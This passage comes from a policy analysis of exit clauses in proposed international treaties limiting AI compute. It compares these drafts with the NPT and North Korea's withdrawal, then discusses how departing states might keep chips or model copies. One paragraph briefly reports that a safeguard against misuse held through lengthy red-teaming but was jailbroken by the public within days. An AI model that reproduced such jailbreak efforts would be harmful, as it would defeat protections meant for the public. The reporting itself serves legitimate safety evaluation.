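The drafters accept much of this. They argue that the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal because one country's departure to race for superintelligence might lead others to follow. Replying to a reader online, a member of the team wrote that they imagine a world where leaders are already very worried about superintelligence and are denying AI hardware to outsiders. A country would then choose between having chips for existing AI models as a member and having none, or having chips that are under threat,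 as an outsider. The team member added that this situation deters withdrawal more than the particular terms do.

This answer is reasonable for most countries, which could not build advanced chips without foreign suppliers. It is weaker for the United States and China, which would each keep a large stock of chips if they broke the agreement. It also assumes that the fear which produced the agreement persists, but the hard case for any exit clause is a later government that does not share that fear.

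The clause is still useful in that case, though it is more valuable as an early warning than as a way out. A state that plans no dangerous training can prove it by giving up its clusters, so refusing is strong evidence that it intends to do such training. The other states could then begin sanctions, or prepare for something worse, before any training run started.

The same team member expressed little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms, said the team had no particular expertise in them, and expected much negotiation over them. The If Anyone Builds It draft similarly warns that its writers are not policymakers or well versed in international law. They also acknowledge that sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not end its nuclear programme.

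### Whether the terms can bind a state that has left

One legal objection is that a treaty does not bind a state that has left it, or create obligations for an outsider without its consent.

This objection does not apply to the surrender requirement, because the state must comply while it is still a member, and it does not get back the chips it has handed over. But Article XV does not forbid a former member from rebuilding its stock, and the other members would have to rely on export controls and Protective Actions to prevent it.

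Article XII is much more open to legal challenge once a state has left. Members can promise one another not to treat a strike on a data centre as aggression, but a former member is no longer bound by that promise and could respond as it would to any other attack. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first even when an attack is imminent, and a training run is far from an armed attack. The Charter also prevails over conflicting treaties, so a state's consent on joining would be a weak legal basis for bombing it after it left.

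The drafters cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent, but the Security Council imposed those under its own powers, which bind every UN member whatever other treaties it has joined or left. The Council could do the same to a small country that withdrew from an AI agreement, but not to the United States or China, because each has a veto. If either withdrew, the last paragraph of Article XV would describe what the other might do but would have little legal force.

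### Whether major powers would sign

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also concede that it would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets. In return, the United States and China would each get a veto over the coalition's decisions and the right to use their own intelligence services to verify compliance. The drafters expect that a coalition led by both countries could attract nearly all the others.

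The exit terms would be among the hardest parts of the draft to accept. An extraordinary-events clause is meant to let a government leave a treaty when staying would threaten its survival. Article XV keeps the usual wording, but a withdrawing state must surrender its chips during the notice year. If the United States discovered a secret Chinese training programme and withdrew to protect itself, it would lose its chips when it most needed them. A sensible American government would instead suspend its own obligations because of China's breach, or take Protective Actions. Withdrawal under Article XV is therefore a poor option for an innocent party as well as for a state that wants to race.

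Drafters could partly fix this by waiving the surrender requirement when inspectors confirm that another member has committed a serious breach. A threatened state could then withdraw lawfully and keep its chips. But members would have more reason to dispute a finding of breach, and the council that decides such questions needs the accused state's agreement.

Each government would also ask whether the other would comply. Strict exit terms appeal to governments because they bind a rival, as with the long notice periods in Peacock and colleagues' study. An American president who doubted that China would ship its chips abroad would see a heavy obligation on the United States and little protection in return. Chinese leaders would have the same doubt about an American administration elected on a promise to leave.

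MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the draft all at once. Its summary proposes starting with a joint American and Chinese pledge against AI attacks on critical infrastructure, followed by domestic chip tracking, voluntary disclosures and joint tests of verification. Binding limits, including Article XV, would come only after these steps. The early steps would give both governments some experience of each other's honesty before either had to put its data centres at risk. They would also allow time to develop tamper-resistant chip controls. Without those controls, the surrender requirement would depend only on the departing state's goodwill and the threat of force.

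## Short terms and easy exit: the Council of Europe convention and a five-year proposal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft attaches such heavy consequences to lawful withdrawal that a powerful member would be unlikely to choose it. By contrast, any party to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence may leave at any time, on a little over three months' notice. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and governments have already signed it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.

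### The convention's exit clause

Under Article 35 of the Council of Europe's convention (2024), a party can denounce it by notifying the organisation's Secretary General, without giving reasons. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so notice lasts between three and four months, depending on when the notification arrives. The convention has no lock-in period and no survival clause. The Council's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) uses the same formula, so Article 35 probably reflects the Council's drafting habits more than any judgement about AI.

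No government has yet been able to use the clause, because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan but not China. It listed no ratification except the EU's.

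Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty has only a light duty not to defeat its object and purpose. The state can end that duty without any notice period by making clear that it does not intend to join. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe convention for the United States on the day it opened for signature, less than five months before leaving office. The United States had not ratified it by then, so the next administration would not need to withdraw.

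### What easy exit costs when the duties are general

The convention contains few obligations that a hostile government would want to escape. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that protect human rights, democratic processes, transparency and accountability when people build and use AI systems, in a way that suits its own legal system. A country's existing laws may be enough. The duties apply in full to public authorities and anyone acting for them. Each party must also address the risks when private companies build and use AI, but it chooses how and states its choice in a declaration that it may amend at any time.

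The exemptions matter more for limits on AI. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. The convention also excludes national defence entirely, along with most research and development on systems not yet available for use. It would therefore largely not apply to training a new frontier model, which is what a compute limit would restrict.

A new government that disliked the convention could therefore amend its declaration, rely on the security exemption or do very little, without leaving. The other parties would not lose much if it did leave, because one country's weak protection of its own citizens does not make it harder for others to protect theirs. A country's secret training run, by contrast, would put pressure on every rival to follow. Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in treaties whose members are tempted to defect, and the convention's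 short notice fits that pattern.

A departing state would mainly give up its place in the Conference of the Parties, the body of members that would interpret the convention and receive members' reports. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but works mainly as a signal for now, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article about his analysis. Governments improve their reputation by signing, and the broad wording does not force them to change much at home. Portfolio suggests that ratification has been slow because domestic approval takes time and because some governments may fear that the Conference will gradually develop shared expectations that narrow their choices.

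The wording is general because the negotiators wanted many members. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations, reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated them. The Commission and many EU governments thought wide participation more important than precise duties. They could accept general wording because compliance with the EU's own AI Act would already satisfy the convention. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, pressed for flexibility, especially over private companies, because Congress had not settled its own approach. Civil society groups warned that the treaty could become a declaration of principles with little binding force.

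The Council of Europe convention had one ratification after two years, even though it is easy to leave and imposes light duties. This is weak evidence that a lenient exit clause is not enough by itself to draw governments into an AI agreement, since many treaties take years to enter into force and a treaty with light duties also offers little to those who join.

The exit clause hardly matters for the EU, which declared when ratifying that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. If the EU withdrew from the convention, the Act would remain in force until EU legislators changed it.

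### Two drafts for stricter agreements

A compute limit imposes much heavier duties, so its exit terms matter more. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) proposes banning AI systems above 10²⁴ computing operations, the same figure that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later used. A state could withdraw on six months' notice under an extraordinary-events clause, and it would have to explain the events to the UN Secretary-General. That is half the notice required by the institute's Article XV, and the state would not have to surrender its chips. A state with large data centres could spend the six months preparing and start a forbidden training run on the day its withdrawal took effect.

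The treaty has no end date. Members would review the threshold at least once a year, and Miotti and Wasil expect the threshold to fall as better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. A future agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

*An international project to develop AGI*, an unfinished proposal from the research organisation Forethought, contains a plain-English treaty with no exit clause. The treaty would set up a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began in the 1960s under interim arrangements, and the treaty is also interim. Members would have to agree permanent arrangements within five years of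 developing such AI, or by 2045 if that came sooner, but the treaty does not provide for what happens if they fail to agree.

States would still have reasons to stay in the treaty. Members promise not to train models above 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. In return they get votes, a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips, which a state would presumably lose by leaving. But a non-member that respects the training limit and does not attack members can stay "in good standing", which entitles it to a smaller share of the profits and access to the project's AI services. A non-member that exceeds the limit loses those benefits and all AI-related trade.

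These penalties are better graded than those in the institute's draft. A government that objected to the project but did not want to race would face a moderate penalty for leaving, and one that left in order to race would face a much heavier one. The scheme is weakest against the United States, which would hold 52 per cent of the votes. A finding that a country is not in good standing takes two-thirds, so unless a departing member lost its votes, the other members could not make that finding against an American government that left.

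Forethought puts other obstacles in the way of an American exit. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted models, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Finke's proposal assumes that no such switches exist.

### Five years to decide when the limits can relax

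Finke is mainly concerned with how an agreement should end once it has served its purpose. The treaties he surveys, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, mostly provide for a member that wants to leave early, and none sets out conditions that would end the whole treaty.

Finke imagines that the NATO members and China have signed an agreement limiting compute, while some non-members have some ability to develop frontier AI, though a weaker one. Members could raise the limit in steps as the danger receded. He calls the test for raising it a relaxation condition, and he judges possible conditions by four criteria.

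- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies work to satisfy it on paper or someone tries to keep the limits in place for other reasons.
- Verifiability is whether all members can tell, from evidence they trust, that the condition has been met.
- Preservation of sovereignty is whether a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI.
- Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

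Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking depends on his assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when they accepted international inspections that they might otherwise have refused. He expects governments that are less convinced of the risk to care more about the other three. A successor government that doubts the danger would therefore rank its priorities differently when judging the agreement than the government that signed it.

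His table gives the following ratings, which are his own qualitative judgements.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
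| One AI project run jointly by many countries | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy. It covers research on making AI safe as well as society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, mass unemployment and other effects. But it is hard to define as a treaty condition. Finke describes tests of a safeguard against misuse in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of an AI system, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had made passing the first test the condition for relaxing its limits would have relaxed them because of a misleading result.

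Finke proposes imposing the limits now and writing the conditions for relaxing them later. He adapts this from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members first committed to research and agreed on binding restrictions two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. He thinks AI is moving too fast to leave the restrictions until later.

The agreement would last five years. During that time the members would set up a new organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. The members would then have to accept them. If they could not agree within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw at any time because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

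The weak point is disagreement among the members, because an extension needs their agreement and a government that wants the limits to end only has to refuse. Under the institute's draft, by contrast, the limits continue until every council member agrees to change them. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members might be enough to move to the next phase, but the group would surely include the United States and China, and either could still refuse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 after the one extension its terms allowed.

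Five years is also a long time to keep a compute limit at one level. Finke notes that such a limit would not pause AI progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a training run at the limit after five years would achieve as much as a run using about 240 times that compute at the start. Restrictions on research might slow that trend. Without them, the members would be deciding whether to renew a limit that had already become much less effective.

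### Where the four months come from

Finke matches the notice period to the time a lagging outsider with enough chips would need to build a data centre, so that members are free to respond before it catches up. He uses the four months it took to build the fastest large site so far, rather than twelve months for a gigawatt site.

The reasoning works if the members detect the construction at once. If they give notice of withdrawal on the day construction begins, they are free on the day it finishes, and both sides can start training at the same time. If they detect it two months late, four months' notice leaves them two months behind. Finke notes, however, that a reliable system for tracking chips would give the members earlier warning and make a longer notice period safe. He also warns that construction times could fall, especially if the agreement restricted training runs that smaller data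 centres could handle.

A notice period also has to restrain a member that wants to leave and race, and four months is short for that purpose. But a longer period helps less than it seems to, because the departing state can build during it. The table shows how many months would pass between the state's notice and the start of a forbidden training run.

| Notice period | Time to build the data centre | If the state may build during notice | If it may not |
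|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 4 | 8 |
| 4 months | 12 months | 12 | 16 |
| 12 months | 4 months | 12 | 16 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 12 | 24 |

If a state still has to build a gigawatt data centre, raising the notice period from four months to twelve gives no extra warning unless the agreement also forbids construction. The United States and China already have large data centres, so in their case almost all the warning would come from the notice period, and each extra month would add to it.

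Short notice is therefore better for self-defence and long notice for restraint. Drafters could require four months' notice when inspectors confirm that a non-member is building up, and a year or more otherwise. Finke's clause allows four months in either case. He includes withdrawal because of the danger from outside, but the departing state decides for itself what counts as an extraordinary event, so a president who only wanted faster economic growth could also leave on four months' notice.

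Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size and guns of warships, and to disputed withdrawals from nuclear arms control treaties. The naval treaty is an awkward precedent because it let members leave. It bound them until the end of 1936, and any member could end it then or later by giving two years' notice, without explanation. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on schedule. By Finke's own account, several parties had already violated it in spirit or outright. The treaty is better evidence for a long lock-in than for having no exit, and even for a lock-in the evidence is only moderate.

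Removing the clause also conflicts with Finke's view that members would start cheating early if nobody could shut down their chips. Without it, a government could not lawfully leave before the five years ended.

### Preparing for the last day

A fixed end date lets everyone plan ahead. Finke expects companies confident of a lapse to prepare for it. Based on his figures for building times, a company that expected the limits to end on 1 January 2033 could begin building a gigawatt data centre a year earlier and start training as soon as they ended. He also warns that these companies and others could concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision.

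Limits on construction and chip purchases would prevent this but make the agreement harder to enforce. Companies would also help cause the lapse they benefit from, because once they had spent billions on new data centres, they would have much more to lose from a renewal. Members could reduce this problem by deciding on renewal well before the end date, or by using a rolling term like that of the North American trade pact, whose members can extend it long before it runs out.

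### One agreement and one hostile president

Suppose an AI agreement enters into force on 1 January 2028, and a United States president who opposes it takes office on 20 January 2029 for a term ending on 20 January 2033. Suppose too that the president may withdraw without Congress and gives notice on the first day the agreement allows.

| Exit terms | United States free from | Time left in the presidency |
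|---|---|---|
| The Council of Europe's terms | 1 May 2029 | 3 years 8½ months |
| Four months' notice | 20 May 2029 | 3 years 8 months |
| Six months' notice | 20 July 2029 | 3 years 6 months |
| Twelve months' notice | 20 January 2030 | 3 years |
| Three-year lock-in, then twelve months' notice | 1 January 2032 | Just over 1 year |
| Five-year term with no earlier exit | 1 January 2033 | 19 days |
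| Four-year lock-in, then thirteen months' notice | 1 February 2033 | None |

Notice periods of ordinary length leave the president at least three years to race. The Paris Agreement's combination of lock-in and notice kept the United States in for almost all of one presidency, but it would do less here because the agreement has already been in force for a year when the president takes office. The five-year term covers all but the last 19 days of the presidency, so the hostile government decides on renewal, and a successor elected in November 2032 to save the agreement would take office after it had lapsed. A six-year term would give that successor almost a year to negotiate.

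Finke's complete proposal sets a five-year term but also allows withdrawal on four months' notice, so it binds this president far less than the term suggests. If the United States gave notice in January 2029, it would be free in May, less than 17 months after the agreement began.

To outlast this presidency, the lock-in and notice period would together have to last just over five years. The president could give notice in January 2032, but the withdrawal would not take effect until February 2033. The next president would have 12 days in office to revoke the notice, as the Vienna Convention allows. If the hostile president won a second term, the combined period would need to exceed nine years.

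A lock-in also expires while governments that support the agreement are in office. If a supporter won the 2028 election and an opponent took office in January 2033, the four-year lock-in would be over, and the country could leave in February 2034 after thirteen months' notice. A notice period applies in full whenever a government decides to leave, but it would have to be longer than four years to outlast any single presidential term. None of the AI drafts has a notice period close to that long. Drafters could instead make the lock-in recur, as International Labour Organization conventions do.

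Longer terms make a breach more tempting. A president who can leave lawfully in four months gains little by breaking the agreement, but one who must wait four years, when the country's lead over China is only about seven months, might expel the inspectors instead. The lock-in would not prevent this, so a term long enough to outlast a hostile presidency would need a means of enforcement, such as kill switches, that worked without that president's cooperation.

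## North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea is the only country to have left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It expelled the inspectors first, left on one day's notice and then built the weapons the treaty had forbidden. Its withdrawal is the closest precedent for a state leaving an AI agreement in order to race.

The treaty dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and non-nuclear-weapon states. The second group promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps account of their nuclear material and inspects their plants. In return, Article IV gives every member a right to take part in exchanges of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful nuclear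 energy.

### Article X

The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes the official text on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Article X contains the usual extraordinary-events test. A party that leaves must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events were. Some secondary accounts, including Finke's, wrongly give six months.

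The NPT's negotiators took the standard for withdrawal from the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and added requirements to state reasons and notify the Security Council. Brazil objected that the additions would limit the right to leave. The Soviet delegate replied that the treaty's effectiveness would inevitably depend on the Council's powers. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, conclude that the drafters wanted the Council to examine each withdrawal and to delay or restrain one that threatened peace. Bunn had served on the American delegation. But Article X requires only that the Council receive the notice. The Council's power to act comes from the UN Charter, and any permanent member can veto its use.

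The article's second paragraph set an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 the parties chose to continue it indefinitely. They did not have the option of letting the treaty lapse, and the majority's choice bound everyone. In Finke's five-year plan, by contrast, a government can end the limits by refusing an extension. An AI agreement with the NPT's wording would keep a scheduled decision on its future without giving any one government that power.

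### A notice taken back on the 89th day

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. According to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010), the Soviet Union had apparently made membership a condition for supplying two reactors. The treaty allowed 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years.

According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspections that began in 1992 suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council, but China would accept nothing stronger than a call to comply. On the 89th day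 of the notice period, during talks with the United States, North Korea "suspended" its withdrawal.

Article X does not mention suspending a withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke its notice before it takes effect, and it ought to have to give notice again if it later decides to leave. In a letter that the United Nations (1994) circulated, North Korea claimed a "unique status" as a state that had only paused its withdrawal. It allowed inspectors only limited access, and in May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its main reactor in a way that prevented them from working out the reactor's history.

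The United States seriously considered military action. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter defused the crisis, and in October the two governments concluded the Agreed Framework. Under the agreement, an American-led consortium would build two reactors of a different type, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, and supply fuel oil in the meantime. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme. It would also remain in the NPT, according to the terms listed by NTI, a nuclear security organisation.

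North Korea therefore lost very little in its first attempt to leave. The IAEA stopped its non-medical technical aid, but North Korea gained the promise of two power stations. The other side also gained something substantial, because inspectors confirmed that North Korea produced no plutonium during the freeze, which lasted until 2002. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe withdrawal as a bargaining move, and this one succeeded. It also taught North Korea that it could get concessions in exchange for a notice of withdrawal.

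### One day's notice

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea later denied it. The consortium stopped the fuel oil shipments from December. North Korea ended the freeze, began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December.

On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that 89 days of the 1993 notice period had already run and only one was left. KCNA (2003), the state news agency, blamed American hostility and called the IAEA a tool of the United States. According to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003), the government also said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons".

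Lawyers disagreed about whether the withdrawal was valid. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, argued that it did not matter whether North Korea's complaints were true, because Article X leaves each party to judge its own extraordinary events. Customary law might require good faith, but the treaty does not assign anyone to check for it. The short notice was a breach, but the treaty words the three months' notice as a promise, so breaking it did not necessarily undo the withdrawal. A state that could show harm might only have a claim to compensation.

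According to NTI, the general view is that North Korea's withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement. Neither the parties collectively nor the Security Council ever confirmed this. At later NPT conferences, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate but did not display it.

The International Peace Institute offers a reason why the other parties avoided taking a position on North Korea's withdrawal. If they had accepted it, they would have had to choose between doing nothing, which would suggest that a state may prepare a weapons programme and then leave, and punishing a state for using a right the treaty gives it. Their silence also made it easier for North Korea to return, but it meant that no conference had to settle what should follow a withdrawal.

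Drafters of an AI agreement could easily avoid part of this dispute by requiring a state that takes back its withdrawal notice to serve the full notice period if it gives notice again, and by providing that no withdrawal takes effect before that period ends.

### What leaving cost, and when

The withdrawal itself brought almost no penalty. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, and in April the Council expressed "concern". In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Ford, an American assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation until 2021, blames China for preventing anything more until North Korea tested a bomb. North Korea had already lost the fuel oil, and the consortium never finished the reactors.

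North Korea announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. That September, in talks with five other governments, it promised to abandon them and return to the treaty. The deal soon stalled over the reactors North Korea still wanted and over American action against a Macao bank that held its money. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, three years and nine months after leaving the treaty.

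Five days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006), the resolution banned supplies of heavy arms, nuclear technology and luxury goods, froze the assets of people and organisations connected with the weapons programme, and restricted those people's travel. North Korea's ambassador called the resolution "gangster-like".

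The resolution also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and ordered it to act as though the treaty still bound it. Paulus and Müller (2006), in *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*, point out that North Korea could not lawfully escape these duties, although it had been free to leave the treaty. This is the strongest legal response to withdrawal by a state without a veto, but its practical effect was much weaker.

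Pressure and rewards together led North Korea to shut down its main nuclear site in 2007 and begin dismantling it, in return for fuel oil and the release of its frozen money. In 2008 the United States removed it from a list of state sponsors of terrorism. The process broke down over whether North Korea had declared all its nuclear material, and over a rocket launch. North Korea carried out another nuclear test in May 2009, and the UN Security Council repeatedly tightened sanctions until 2017, by which time North Korea had intercontinental missiles.

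The timing of the penalties probably explains much of this failure. In early 2003 North Korea could have reversed course by readmitting inspectors. After October 2006 it would have had to give up a working bomb, which its leaders regarded as protection against the United States. They could also trade partial steps back toward compliance for concessions more than once, and returning to the NPT became one of the steps they offered. China voted for sanctions but objected to the cargo inspections meant to enforce them.

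An AI agreement would need penalties that take effect before the equivalent of a nuclear test, because a forbidden training run might be over within weeks. Sanctions would have to begin when a state expelled inspectors or gave notice of withdrawal without the required safeguards. North Korea did both years before its first test.

### Leaving with what membership supplied

Treaty members may export nuclear equipment to a non-nuclear state only under safeguards, and North Korea's safeguards agreement lasted only as long as its membership. A state can therefore import nuclear technology as a member, leave on three months' notice, and no longer be bound by its promise not to build nuclear weapons or subject to inspections. Bunn and Rhinelander argue that to build such weapons, North Korea would have to use technology it had acquired as a member, which other countries had arguably supplied only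 because it was one.

North Korea made this gap famous, but it is a poor example because returning foreign equipment would have removed little that it needed. The Soviet Union supplied its first research reactor in the 1960s, long before North Korea joined the treaty. From 1979 North Korea built its own reactors and fuel plants, and it mined its own uranium. It mainly gained time from the treaty, since its main reactor ran for about six years before any inspector could examine its plutonium production.

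Governments have proposed several remedies since.

- **Liability for earlier violations.** Germany proposed in 2004 that a state should remain accountable after leaving for breaches it committed as a member, and should have no right to leave while in breach or under accusation. The first half restates existing law. The second would have made North Korea's withdrawal invalid, which would have given other states a firmer legal basis for responding but no new means of doing so.
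- **Return of equipment.** France argued that a departing state should lose the use of materials and technology it had acquired as a member. In 2008 the United States and South Korea also called for all nuclear cooperation with such a state to stop.
- **Safeguards that outlast membership.** Luxembourg proposed that a departing state's existing nuclear facilities stay under inspection and serve only peaceful uses. An older type of IAEA agreement already works this way, because it covers particular facilities whether or not the country belongs to the NPT.
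- **Automatic Security Council review.** Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left, proposed that the Council decide in advance to treat any notice of withdrawal as a threat to peace, or at least any notice from a state already in breach. Members would then have settled the most contested legal point before a crisis, although each set of sanctions would still need a vote.

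Thirty-nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, combined much of this in a working paper for the 2015 NPT Review Conference, *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. It recommended a final IAEA inventory during the three-month notice period, lifelong safeguards on supplied equipment, and the return or dismantling of that equipment if the supplier asked. It also stated that no announcement could shorten the notice period. Much of the wording was cautious, such as the statement that suppliers "could" develop mechanisms. The conference ended without an agreed outcome.

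Ford wrote in about 2022 that governments had adopted only one such measure, Resolution 1887 of 2009. It "encouraged" suppliers to secure the return of equipment and "urged" them to make permanent safeguards a condition of sale, but neither request is binding. Ford attributes the deadlock to states that may themselves want to leave, to non-aligned countries that consider the treaty unfair, and to Russian and Chinese tolerance of proliferation that mainly troubles the United States. Russia and China's support for the 2015 paper is somewhat at odds with the last explanation, though agreeing to recommendations is easier than voting for sanctions.

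Ford also concedes that tightening the exit after states have joined changes the terms they accepted, and that a country abandoned by its allies and facing invasion might have a sound reason to leave. Ford therefore wants willing governments to act without the Council, by passing laws that automatically sanction a violator that leaves and by writing return clauses into their supply contracts. This approach suits AI chips better than nuclear equipment because very few countries can make the most advanced chips, so a small group of suppliers could enforce it.

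### Iran's threats to leave

Iran has threatened to leave the treaty for years, and the threats became more serious after Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025. Parliament then ordered the government to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, with 221 of the 223 members present voting in favor, according to a report by the Lebanese outlet Al-Manar, *نواب إيرانيون يطالبون بإدراج مشاريع الانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية*. Iran restricted inspections but remained a member. It also stayed in that September, when the UN sanctions that had been lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal returned.

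The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A memorandum in June set 60 days for a final settlement, but none was reached in that time. In September Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had not decided whether to leave the treaty and that its decision would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Members of parliament had registered at least ten withdrawal bills by 1 November, the day the foreign minister repeated that Iran was a member and kept its commitments. On 23 November the head of parliament's security committee said that parliament would pass a bill urgently once the leadership decided. The Kremlin does not want Iran to leave, according to *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*, a report in the Russian newspaper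 Kommersant. By early December Iran had not given notice of withdrawal.

Supporters of withdrawal argue that the treaty did not protect Iran from attack. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, describes a hardline party's claim that the recent wars prove that Iran needs a nuclear deterrent. The former diplomat Hossein Mousavian replies that if Iran left, it would lose legal and diplomatic protection and be exposed to further strikes before it had a credible weapon. The Iranian news report *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است* (Tabnak) summarises his argument.

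Mousavian's warning describes a real deterrent, which depends on the danger a state faces between leaving the treaty and building a weapon. North Korea survived that period partly because it could already threaten Seoul. But a threat of force deters withdrawal only if staying in keeps a state safe. A government that was attacked while a member has less reason to fear leaving. The same would apply to Protective Actions under an AI agreement.

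Iran also shows how close a treaty member can get to a nuclear weapon before it gives notice of withdrawal. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reports that Iranian law allows uranium enrichment to 60 per cent, well above what civilian power normally needs and below the roughly 90 per cent associated with weapons. If a state in that position withdrew, the treaty's three-month notice period would give other members little warning.

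### Chips and trained models

An AI agreement would probably offer a bargain like the NPT's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A member could build up its data centres and expertise under the agreement, then withdraw and keep them.

The nuclear remedies transfer fairly well to chips. Like an enrichment plant, a large data centre is expensive, hard to hide and possible to dismantle, and inspectors can count what is inside. A return clause would hurt most countries far more than it would have hurt North Korea, though it would affect the United States and China less. A data centre is also easier to convert to forbidden uses than a nuclear plant, since chips that run permitted models can usually train forbidden ones.

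A trained model is a file, so a departing state could return its copy and keep another, and no inspection could prove that it had deleted them all. Designs for enrichment technology can also be copied, as Pakistan's A. Q. Khan showed when he took some from the Netherlands in the 1970s, but building a plant from them takes years. A copied model works as soon as someone loads it onto enough chips, and it can then write code, help with research and produce training data for a successor. Safeguards that continued after withdrawal could monitor the chips but would probably not detect a hidden copy of the model.

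Safeguards therefore have to be in place before a member leaves. Members could use advanced models through a service that runs in another country, and the provider could cut off access when a state left. They could also divide the encrypted model among several governments, as Forethought proposes for its joint project, so that none has a usable copy. Either arrangement gives members more to lose by leaving, but it also makes them dependent on whoever runs the service, and smaller countries might refuse to join. Neither would recover models that anyone can already download.

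A copied model would stay valuable for longer if the agreement succeeded in limiting AI development. The best models would then improve slowly, so the copy would remain close to them for as long as the other members complied, whereas in an open race newer systems would overtake it within months.

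## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and New START: unlimited duration against a fixed term

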